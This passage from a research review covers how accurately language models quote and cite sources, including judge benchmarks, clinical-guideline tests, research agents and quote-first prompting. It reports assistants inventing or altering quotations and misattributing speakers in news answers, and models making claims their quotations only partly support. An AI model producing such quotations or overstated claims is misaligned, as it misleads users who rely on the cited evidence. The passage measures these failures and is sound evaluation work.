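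The largest group of ambiguous cases, 38%, involved incomplete or indirect information in the document, such as a missing first name. Another 30% involved vague wording or words with several meanings. In 20%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. A further 10% involved numerical precision, such as whether "1000.3" supports "1000".

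Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of judges. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, and its macro-F1 rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest overall, at 88.7%, when its instructions included nine worked examples.

Problems in the test data therefore explain part of the automatic judges' apparent weakness. ExpertQA, the hardest collection in AttributionBench, also had the highest share of ambiguous cases here, at 14 in 100. But the 88.7% cannot be compared directly with AttributionBench's 80%, because the examples differ and the cleaning removed many hard cases. Judges still struggled with claims that required multi-step reasoning. On one benchmark of such claims, o1 scored 75.1% and MiniCheck 59.3%.

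### Judging a citation against all the retrieved passages

Even with perfect labels, an entailment judge checks only the passages that the system cited. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that this is not enough to assess a citation. In their example, a system cites a science-fiction film script for inertia. The script may support the sentence, but a physics text would be a better source if the search had found one. In other cases, a citation fails because it supports only part of a sentence, even though no better source was available.

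Some sentences need no citation, such as those that restate the question or calculate something from the system's own earlier sentences, like the calories in an Oreo without its filling. ALCE still gives these sentences a recall of 0 if they are uncited.

For their dataset, CiteBench, Xu and colleagues had people assess 1,200 answers that four language models had written to 300 questions. Each question came with ten retrieved passages. The annotators worked through each answer in three steps:

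1. **Locate the basis of each sentence.** They read all the passages and decided whether the sentence rested on them, on the user's question, on earlier sentences in the answer or on the model's own knowledge. Only sentences that rested on the passages went on to the next step.
2. **Edit the citations.** They could delete a citation that was misleading, redundant or worse than another available source. They could also add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weaker source or increase credibility.
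3. **Rate the original citations.** A 5 meant full support with nothing missing or unnecessary. A 1 meant no support, or only irrelevant or misleading citations.

Three people annotated each answer separately. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.980 for the basis of the sentences and 0.774 for the ratings. They traced 87% of sentences to the passages, and 62% of the ratings were 5s.

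CiteEval-Auto, the automatic version, has a language model follow the same steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, its scores for individual sentences had a linear correlation of 0.731 with the human ratings, compared with 0.409 for ALCE's recall, which uses an older entailment model. For whole answers, the correlations were 0.668 for CiteEval-Auto and 0.223 for ALCE's recall.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of CiteEval-Auto's method. Another support check, also run with GPT-4o, reached a sentence-level correlation of 0.607, so a stronger judge model probably explains some of the difference. The human ratings also reflected redundancy and credibility, which entailment models are not built to assess, while CiteEval-Auto received the annotators' rating guidelines. In a second evaluation that ignored sentences without citations, CiteEval-Auto still did better than the alternatives,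 but its sentence-level correlation fell to 0.469, so much of its success seems to have come from detecting missing citations.

### Claims worded more strongly than their sources

A judge may accept a citation on the right subject even when the claim goes a little too far. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, tested for this with ForceBench, a set of 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage. The passage supports one of them, and the other is slightly stronger in one of five ways:

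| What changes | Claim the passage supports | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk to the child | It results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial's result holds for children with one form of a condition | It holds for patients with the condition |
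| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It currently has nine |
| Number | Ebola's reproduction number is typically 1.5 to 2.0 | It is 2.0 |

Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs and agreed well on which to accept (Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.78). They had to judge whether the passage justified the stronger claim, regardless of whether the claim was true.

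A good judge should give the supported claim the higher score. The violation rate is the share of pairs for which it does not:

violation rate = (pairs where score(stronger claim) ≥ score(supported claim)) ÷ (all pairs)

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested four models from different companies as judges, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked whether the passage supported the claim, with full and partial support among the possible answers, the models had a combined violation rate of 47.2%, counting ties and unusable replies as violations. The rate fell to 24.5% when they were asked whether the passage justified the full strength of the wording. Listing the five kinds of exaggeration in the prompt made no further difference. The rate was 50.9% when the models were told to focus on irrelevant qualities such as fluency.

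Counting shared words produced a violation rate of 32.8%, lower than the models' rates with the ordinary prompt. Word counting gives finely graded scores that probably seldom tie, whereas a model fails a pair if it labels both claims "fully supported", so the lower rate doesn't make word counting a better judge of support. The researchers chose passages where exaggeration was easy to construct, so the violation rates don't indicate how often judges err on ordinary answers. They do show that changing the instructions can halve a judge's failures, so support rates from studies with different prompts may not be comparable.

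### How the text is divided and how much the judge sees

Software has to divide an answer into claims before a judge can assess its citations. ALCE gives its entailment model one sentence at a time. In the trial example, the model would receive "Most of them left because of side effects" without the sentence that identifies "them". CiteEval-Auto avoids this problem by giving the judge the whole answer.

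The way an answer is divided into sentences also determines how partial support is scored. Xu and colleagues discuss a sentence stating that a network hub repeats everything it hears, while a switch can identify and direct traffic. The cited passage supports only the part about the hub, so the sentence has a recall of 0 under ALCE's rule. If the system had written the same content as two sentences with the same citation, one would score 1 and the other 0, for an average of 0.5. CiteEval can give the original sentence an intermediate rating, but never the highest one, because the reader still can't verify all of it.

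In reports that cite web pages, it can also be unclear how much text a citation covers. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested reports from 14 language models. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. People often use citations this way, but if a citation belongs only to the last sentence, the earlier ones can fail because they are checked against a source that wasn't cited for them.

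The judge may also receive only part of the source. To assess whether a web page was relevant, the judge in this study received its first 5,000 characters, fewer than a thousand words of ordinary English, so a relevant section further down a long page would not count. Relevance is also a much easier test to pass than support. All the leading commercial models scored above 80% on relevance, but none reached 80% when a judge checked the facts.

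A language model that judges citations may share weaknesses with the system it assesses. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged citations from Microsoft's New Bing with about 85% accuracy. GPT-4 had also generated New Bing's answers, so the paper warns that this figure may be biased.

### Support from a source the model never used

All these measures compare a claim with a source, regardless of how the model reached the claim. In the trial example, the answer of 180, which the model remembered, would get perfect recall and precision with the full sentence quoted beside it. The wrong answer of 170 would get zero for both, even though the model derived it from the quotation.

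Some experiments show that a source can support a model's claim even if the model was never given that source. Rashkin and colleagues trained two small models to answer questions from the conversation without the source document. Among the answers they could understand, annotators judged that the document fully supported 25.2% from one model and 21.8% from the other. For versions of the models that were given the document, the figures were about 88% and 87%.

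Gao and colleagues found much the same with citations. They had ChatGPT answer the ASQA questions from memory, then used software to attach the best-matching passage to each statement. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model had five passages in its context. Over a quarter of the statements therefore counted as supported, even though the passages were attached too late to influence the answers.

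In both experiments, the researchers knew that the model had not seen the source. When the source is in the context, a support score can't show whether a statement came from the source or from the model's memory. CiteEval's category for a model's own knowledge doesn't solve this problem, because its guidelines reserve that category for content that annotators cannot find in, or infer from, the passages, the question or the rest of the answer. If the model remembers a fact that one of the passages also contains, annotators will attribute the sentence to the passages.

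*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) relies on human labels of which sentences support an answer. These labels can show that a sentence is good evidence, but not that the model relied on it. The paper also mentions two measures designed to test causal influence, both from ContextCite, a method for tracing a model's output to parts of its context.

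## How often are quotations wrong or insufficient?

Current language models usually copy quotations exactly when the prompt tells them to. A more common failure is quoting only part of the evidence a claim needs. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in answers to clinical questions. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1%.

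Error rates like these depend on what the researchers count. Suppose an assistant makes two claims about the trial, one about the number enrolled and one about the number of dropouts. It supports the first with one exact quotation and the second with two, one exact and one that changes 60 to 50. The error rate is one in three if the researchers count quotations. It is zero if they count claims and a claim needs only one exact quotation to pass. It is 100% if they count answers, because the only answer contains an error.

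### A test on clinical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen models from six companies on 222 questions about heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, with three for each of 74 subsections. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient.

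DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the fourteen models, selected the guideline sections for each question, and all fourteen received the same selection. In tests, this method found the question's source section about 92% of the time. The models therefore seldom had to answer without the evidence, which made the conditions favorable.

The prompt asked for two or three short sentences based only on the supplied sections. After each claim, the model had to name a section and copy a short passage from it. The researchers then put each answer through five stages:

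1. **Claim.** Software removes the citations and splits the answer into sentences. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. **Covered.** The claim must have a citation. Each citation covers only the nearest claim before it.
3. **Verbatim.** At least one of the claim's quotations must match the text of the cited section.
4. **Partly supported.** A judge model reads the question, the claim and the matching quotations. The quotations must support at least one point in the claim.
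5. **Fully supported.** The quotations must support every point in the claim.

A claim that fails one stage does not reach the next, and every percentage is a share of all the model's claims.

A quotation can pass the verbatim stage in three ways. It can match the section character for character, or match once software ignores differences in capital letters, spacing, dashes, quotation marks, list bullets and the guideline's own reference numbers. It can also contain an ellipsis, provided that at least two fragments of ten characters or more appear in the section in their original order. A quotation that changed 60 to 50 would fail under all three rules. A model could use an ellipsis to omit an important qualification, but eleven of the fourteen models used one in no more than 0.3% of their citations.

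The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash again, so it also assessed its own answers. Each verdict was the majority of three attempts. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims and their quotations without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.85).

When the two researchers disagreed with the judge, they were usually more lenient. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" ratings. Of the 30 claims it had rated partly supported, one researcher considered four fully supported and the other five. The judge therefore seems slightly too strict, which would make the rates of full support slightly too low.

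### Misquoting and quoting too little

The table shows the percentage of claims that passed each stage for seven of the fourteen models.

| Model | Covered | Verbatim | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
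| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Eleven of the fourteen models had a verbatim quotation for more than 90% of their claims. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-4.7 Flash, which are all small models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often misquoted. Only 69.0% of its 783 citations passed the verbatim check, including 23.9% that passed only after software ignored formatting differences. A quarter of its claims had no citation, and only 56.5% had a verbatim quotation. These figures cover the 345 of its 792 sentences that counted as claims. It often used the quoted text as part of a sentence, so removing the citation left a fragment that did not count.

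GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where most were too far from their claims to count. If a citation could cover up to five claims before it, the model's coverage would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%, but a reader would then have to work out which quotation belonged to which claim. The model also misquoted its sources, with only 66.2% of its citations verbatim.

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 citations were verbatim. But of the 645 claims with a verbatim quotation, the judge found that 399 were only partly supported by their quotations and two were not supported at all.

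The exact figure for Claude Opus 5 varies with the run and the judge. The researchers ran the whole test three times, and the headline result of 37.1% was the lowest. The other runs gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, Claude Opus 5 had full support for 37.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge, 38.9% with GPT-5 mini and 29.6% with Grok 4.3. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 76.9%, 76.3% and 64.1%. GPT-5.4 scored much higher than Claude Opus 5 in every run and with every judge.

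Even with GPT-5.4, a reader has a lot to check. It made 536 claims across the 222 questions, and 131 of them were not fully supported, or more than one for every two questions. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, of which 414 were not fully supported, or nearly two per question.

### What the quotations leave out

When a quotation did not fully support a claim, the judge chose one of four reasons. Across all fourteen models, this happened with 3,145 claims:

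| Failure | What the claim does | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds a point that the quotation does not mention | 2,725 (87%) |
| Strength inflation | Makes a recommendation or finding stronger, such as turning "may consider" into "should" | 293 (9%) |
| Scope inflation | Applies a statement about some patients to a wider group | 115 (4%) |
| Causal upgrade | Turns an association into a cause | 12 (0.4%) |

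Outright conflict was extremely rare. Of the 7,049 claims with a verbatim quotation, the judge found only two that the quotation contradicted.

In a typical unsupported addition, Claude Opus 5 recommended that a pregnant woman take low-dose aspirin from week 12 to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation included the dose and the purpose, but not the week. A clinician who glanced at the quotation would see an exact passage from the right guideline and could easily miss that the starting week was missing from it.

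The counts for overstated claims may be too low, because judges often accept a claim that is slightly stronger than its source, as Wang and colleagues found using ForceBench. The clinical judge's instructions described each kind of overstatement, but the 70 hand-labelled examples tested only its ratings of support, not its choice of failure type.

Longer claims usually contain more details, so they are harder to support fully. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, Claude Opus 5 fully supported 59.3% of those under 25 words but only 28.1% of those with 35 or more. Over half of its claims were that long. GPT-5.4 wrote fewer long claims, and its rate fell much less, from 81.0% to 72.1%.

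Claim length explains only roughly 7 of the 39 percentage points between these models. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short, medium and long claims as GPT-5.4 but kept its own success rate for each length, it would have fully supported about 45% of its claims instead of 37.8%.

Claude Opus 5's quotations left more of the details in its claims uncovered than GPT-5.4's did, even though it quoted more text. It quoted an average of about 285 characters per claim, compared with about 260 for GPT-5.4.

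### Finding the missing evidence

An unsupported addition might be invented, or its evidence might be elsewhere in the guideline. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported claim of this kind and every section the answering model had received. They asked it to copy out passages that supported the claim. Software then checked that the passages were verbatim.

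For Claude Opus 5, this search succeeded with 316 of 345 claims. Counting these with the claims that already had full support raises its total from 37.1% to 85.1%. The total for GPT-5.4 rises from 75.6% to 92.7%, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it reaches only 38.6%, mainly because the search did not cover claims that lacked a verbatim quotation.

The search probably overstates the improvement a little, because DeepSeek V4 Flash itself decided whether the new passages were sufficient, and the software checked only whether they were copied correctly. Still, the result suggests that Claude Opus 5 seldom added details that the guidelines could not support, and that more often it chose quotations that did not cover all of its claims.

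The researchers infer that many of the claims are grounded in the sections the models read. That is reasonable if "grounded" means that the sections support the claims, but Claude Opus 5 could still have remembered details such as the week to start aspirin, rather than taken them from the sections.

### How much the instructions matter

The original prompt asked for a short passage, which may have encouraged models to cut their quotations too soon. The researchers changed only that instruction, to ask for a passage that supports every point in the claim. The average quotation became 27% longer. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, the share that the quotation fully supported rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

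With the new prompt wording, the share of all claims that were fully supported rose from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4, from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5 mini (the best result in the study), and from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 had averaged 41.2% over the three earlier runs, so the new wording probably helped by about 13 points rather than 17. GPT-4.1 mini got worse because it gave citations for fewer of its claims. A better prompt reduced the problem for most models, but nearly half of Claude Opus 5's claims still lacked full support.

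Exact copying may also depend on the instructions. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026), models turned interviews into goals for the education plans of children with special needs. For each concern, the model had to quote the parent. The prompt called for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but included no instruction to copy those words exactly.

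In Chen and Ou's study, GPT-5.4 copied 15 of its 32 quotations verbatim (46.9%). The rate rose to 59.4% when they ignored punctuation. In the clinical study, where the prompt required verbatim text, 97.4% of GPT-5.4's citations passed. The instruction probably explains much of this difference, but the studies also used different tasks, languages and matching rules.

Models also responded very differently to the same loose instruction:

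| Model | Verbatim quotations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

These results come from only ten interviews, all synthetic. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 32 quotations, so it is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. The differences between the top two models and the bottom two are too large to be due to chance alone, but they may not hold for other kinds of text.

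Training can have a similar effect to a clearer instruction. Chen and Ou fine-tuned Breeze-7B, a small model for Traditional Chinese, on examples that taught it to quote parents exactly. On the ten interviews, 7 of its 28 quotations were verbatim before fine-tuning, and 17 of 21 were verbatim afterward. In both cases, software enforced a fixed output format but did not ensure that the quotations matched the interview.

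### Exact copies of the wrong passage

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared three ways of producing quotations with FullCite: instructions alone, constrained decoding, and repairing near misses afterwards. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from ASQA, ExpertQA and the biomedical collection BioASQ.

Their main score for quotations, Snippet-F1, measures how much the quoted text overlaps with a reference passage that annotators chose as the evidence. A higher score means more overlap:

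| Model and questions | Instructions alone | Constrained decoding | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ExpertQA | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ASQA | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, BioASQ | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ExpertQA | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Both constrained decoding and repair beat instructions alone in five of the six comparisons. Repair did at least slightly better than constrained decoding in all six.

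The scores for constrained decoding are low even though it guarantees an exact copy. In the trial example, the reference passage for the number of dropouts would be the sentence containing "60 dropped out". A model could instead copy "Earlier trials of the drug lasted eight weeks" verbatim, which would have almost no overlap with the reference.

A good quotation can still get a low Snippet-F1 score, because another passage might support the claim just as well, or the model might quote one sentence where the reference has three. GPT-5.4 mini produced the references for ASQA and ExpertQA, and the researchers then reviewed and refined them. GPT-5.4 gave all three methods high average ratings when it judged whether the quotations supported the claims. Snippet-F1 therefore measures how often a model finds the expected passage, which is a narrower question than whether its evidence is sufficient.

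Models also seem to cite documents partly based on their position. Each BioASQ question comes with five documents. With instructions alone, 81.8% of citations went to the first two, and constrained decoding left this share almost unchanged, at 83.9%.

The stricter methods made the models cite more consistently. The models gave citations for about 90% of the yes/no questions in BioASQ under either stricter method, compared with only 35.6% with instructions alone. But the stricter methods also produced more refusals, because the system replied that it could not answer from the documents if repeated attempts failed. On ASQA, this happened 56.6% of the time with constrained decoding and 41.7% with repair, but almost never with instructions alone. The highest scores in the table therefore come from a setting in which the system often gave no answer.

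### Altered quotations from news assistants

The researchers in these experiments supplied the documents and set the format, but public assistants usually find their own sources and choose when to quote. The largest audit of their quotations is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, in which 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries took part.

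Journalists assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 common news questions in May and June 2025. For direct quotations, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the assistant named the right speaker.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% (about 126) had significant problems with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also used the fewest quotations. The affected answers made up just under 5% of all answers assessed.

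An earlier BBC study found that 13% of the quotations that assistants took from BBC articles were either altered or missing from the cited article, according to The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* (2025). The later study's 12% is instead a share of the answers that contain quotations. An answer with five good quotations and one bad one would count as one failure in one answer in the later study, but as one failure in six quotations in the earlier one. The two figures therefore can't show whether quoting improved.

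In one example from the later audit, the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. The answer attributed two quotations to the union and the city council that appear to be invented, and it altered a third. The union leader had said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of the same size, which is close in meaning but not her wording.

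Other alterations changed the meaning. In a statement on Turkey, the European Parliament said that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity quoted this without naming a speaker and changed the ending to say the criteria "remain unmet". ChatGPT reproduced a remark about Ukraine's minerals deal but attributed it to President Zelensky, although the cited source correctly named the economy minister. A text search would catch the altered quotations, but it would miss the misattributed one because the words are in the source.

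Sourcing problems were more common than misquotation. Of all 2,709 answers, 31% had a significant sourcing problem, such as a claim that the cited source did not support or no source. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other three assistants.

The audit covers what assistants did for ordinary users in mid-2025, and newer versions may behave differently. The broadcasters also have a stake in how AI companies treat their work, and journalists judged which problems counted as "significant". The altered quotations are less open to dispute because anyone can compare them with the source.

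### Citations from research agents

Deep research agents search the web many times and write long reports. They usually cite whole pages instead of quoting them, so readers have to find the evidence there themselves. In "Cited but Not Verified", Onweller and colleagues tested agents built on 14 models, using 130 research questions. For each page cited for a claim, they scored whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

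| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support in the clinical study, at 78.3% of claims, but one of the lowest here. Its sources may explain part of the difference, because here it had to find its own web pages, while the clinical study gave it the right guideline sections. The scoring also differs. If a claim cites two sources that each support half of it, the clinical judge considers both quotations together and can accept the claim. Onweller and colleagues assess each page separately, so the same claim can count as two failures.

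The researchers also varied how many searches and other tool calls an agent could make. With a limit of 2, GPT-5.4's pages supported the facts in 78.6% of pairs. The rate fell to 45.9% with a limit of 10, declined slowly to 37.2% at 100, and dropped to 16.7% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell more gradually, from 80.0% to 57.9%. Relevance stayed above 92% for both models.

Onweller and colleagues interpret this as information overload, in which a model with many sources fails to match each fact to its source. That would fit the pattern of relevant pages that don't support the claim. But an agent that searches more may also write more detailed claims, which are harder to support, as the clinical study found with longer sentences. The experiment did not hold the claims constant, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

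## Does quoting first give better answers and better citations?

Quoting first has often improved answers, mostly when older or smaller models read long documents. But many of the experiments also made other changes, such as adding worked examples or a second model, and they rarely gave the systems with and without quoting the same amount of computation. Some studies found that quoting made answers or citations worse.

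### Anthropic's test with long documents

An early test came from the company that still recommends the method. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes an experiment on a government document published after the models' training data ended, which made it unlikely that they already knew its contents. The experiment had four steps:

1. Claude wrote five multiple-choice questions about each section of the document, with four options per question.
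2. Claude Instant 1.2, a small model, answered each question from the relevant passage alone. Anthropic discarded the 10% or so that it got wrong.
3. For each remaining question, the researchers joined random sections into a "collage" of about 70,000 to 95,000 tokens. The relevant passage was at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.
4. The model answered with several prompts, some of which included example questions. Each prompt had one version with a scratchpad, where the model first copied relevant quotations, and one without.

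For Claude Instant, the scratchpad helped in every direct comparison, but combining it with examples could reduce accuracy when the passage was at the end of the document. Anthropic suggested that the examples had pushed the passage further from the answer.

The larger Claude 2 improved from 0.939 to 0.961, which is 36% fewer errors. The lower score came from a plain prompt and the higher one from the prompt that had worked best for Claude Instant. That prompt combined the scratchpad with examples, so the gain can't be credited to quoting alone. The Claude Instant comparisons isolate quoting better, but they don't control for the extra computation the model used by writing more text before answering.

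### Claude 2.1 and the out-of-place sentence

A few months later, *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023) reported a far larger gain. When Anthropic started the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", its score on Anthropic's evaluation rose from 27% to 98%.

Tests of this kind hide a sentence in a long document and ask about it. In one test, the sentence recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and the document was a collection of startup essays. According to a statement quoted in AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer when a document didn't contain enough information to justify one. The company believed this made the model less likely to answer from a sentence that looked out of place. The model did not have this problem with sentences that belonged in the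 document.

That contrast suggests that the errors came more from the model declining to answer than from failing to find the text, because a model that could not search a long document should have struggled with both kinds of sentence. The added words also made it harder for the model to decline, because the natural way to continue them is to copy a sentence. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports that accuracy also improved for sentences that fitted their surroundings, so the added words may have helped the search too.

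Newer models have little room for such a gain. Chroma's *Context Rot* notes that recent models score almost perfectly on hidden-sentence tests, although in its own experiments they became less reliable as the input grew. From Claude 4.6 onward, Anthropic also no longer lets developers write the start of the model's reply.

### Replacing the document with quotations

Bezerra and Weigang (2025), in *LLMQuoter*, gave one model the job of quoting and another the job of answering. They used 600 questions from HotpotQA, a collection that requires combining facts from Wikipedia. The same models answered from the full context and from quotations alone, and GPT-4 judged the answers:

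| Answering model | Full context | Quotations only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 24.4% | 62.2% | 37.8 points |
| Llama 3B | 57.7% | 83.0% | 25.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 88.5% | 12.7 points |

These gains overstate what a real system could achieve, because Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the quotations after seeing the correct answers. For a question about which city administers Rugao, Gemini was given the answer "Nantong" and returned the sentence naming it. The table therefore shows how well a model answers after a stronger model, given the correct answer, has removed nearly all the other text. The answering models had less to read, but the comparison leaves out the computation Gemini used to choose the quotations.

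LLMQuoter is a 3-billion-parameter model that Bezerra and Weigang trained to find quotations without seeing the answer. Training raised the F1 between its quotations and Gemini's from 41.3% to 69.1%. Because the match is still imperfect, answers based on its quotations would probably be less accurate than those in the table.

The paper also claims an advantage over RAFT, which trains a single model to quote, reason and answer in one response. The two methods' scores are not comparable, because RAFT's accuracy of 35.3% came from a different model, Llama 2 7B, which scored 26.4% on the full context without that training.

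### Quoting from memory

*Tree-of-Quote Prompting Improves Factuality and Attribution in Multi-Hop and Medical Reasoning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model breaks a question into simpler subquestions and answers each with a quotation it recalls "according to Wikipedia" or another source. Software scores the quotation with QUIP, a measure of matching text, and prompts the model for another if the score is too low. The model then either answers the original question or writes another subquestion.

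The researchers compared this with asking the question directly, with chain-of-thought prompting (writing out reasoning steps before answering) and with Chain-of-Quote, which puts quotations in the reasoning but does not score them. The table gives accuracy for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions without documents. For the other two sets, which come with documents, it gives the percentage of answers that a model judged equivalent to the reference answer.

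| Questions and model | Question only | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-Quote | Tree-of-Quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 73.4 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| StrategyQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 65.9 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 81.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-4o | 78.4 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 64.0 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| MuSiQue, DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

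On StrategyQA, Chain-of-Quote did about as well as chain-of-thought, so quotations alone seem to have added little. The improvement came with the full Tree-of-Quote procedure of subquestions, scoring and retries, which used about twice the time and tokens of chain-of-thought. Extra computation probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a method that adds a checking step used even more computation and scored only 76.4% on StrategyQA with GPT-4o.

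With DeepSeek-V3 on MuSiQue, Tree-of-Quote scored 9 points lower than asking the question directly. Xu and colleagues suspect the model's training is the cause. They also found that encouraging outside references can hurt performance when the answer should come from the supplied documents. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o scored 88.6% whether it used Tree-of-Quote or chain-of-thought.

The gain also depends on how strictly researchers score the wording. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with GPT-4o, Tree-of-Quote beat chain-of-thought by 21.8 points when answers had to match the reference exactly, but by only 2.4 points when they had to mean the same thing. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found a similar effect with methods that optimize the text in a model's context. One method improved Gemma 4's score by 6.1 points, but most of that gain came from following the answer format, since it fell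 to 1.5 points once a second model had extracted final answers from the responses marked wrong.

### Better citations without better answers

*CoTAR* (Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) tests quoting first more directly. GPT-4 answers each question in a single response, and the only change is whether it lists its evidence before answering. The reference answers mix copied text with the writer's own words.

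When the answer had to cite exact stretches of text, listing them first raised the average citation score from 77.8 to 81.9 and the score for exact copying from 81.2 to 89.9. Average answer quality barely changed, from 75.1 to 75.9. When the answer had to cite whole passages instead, listing exact text first slightly lowered the citation score, from 68.3 to 67.1. Extraction seems to help most when the citations have to be as detailed as the extracted text.

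Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with adding citations afterward. In their basic prompt for citing during writing, each citation follows its claim, so this was not a test of quoting first. Correctness here combines the precision and recall of the citations against a reference list, and coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the response. The table shows the versions of both approaches that searched for sources, using Llama 3.1 8B:

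| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Adding citations afterward gave higher coverage than citing during writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. The trade-off was largest on FEVER with more elaborate methods, where citing during writing reached 93.7% correctness and 27.2% coverage, while citing afterward reached 76.6% correctness and 74.4% coverage. The methods also took different amounts of time, so they were not matched on computation.

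Some of the figures are hard to interpret. Coverage is defined almost identically to recall, yet the two often differ widely. On ALCE, adding citations after answering scored 88.1% for correctness without search and 34.0% with it, although the paper concludes that search is the main source of good citations.

Human raters scored citing afterward higher on "answer correctness", 78% against 69%, although they were judging support rather than correctness. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterward for high-stakes uses, but Wallat and colleagues class such citations as unfaithful by design.

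### When quoting makes answers worse

*LongCite* (2024) proposes a simple measure of what citations cost:

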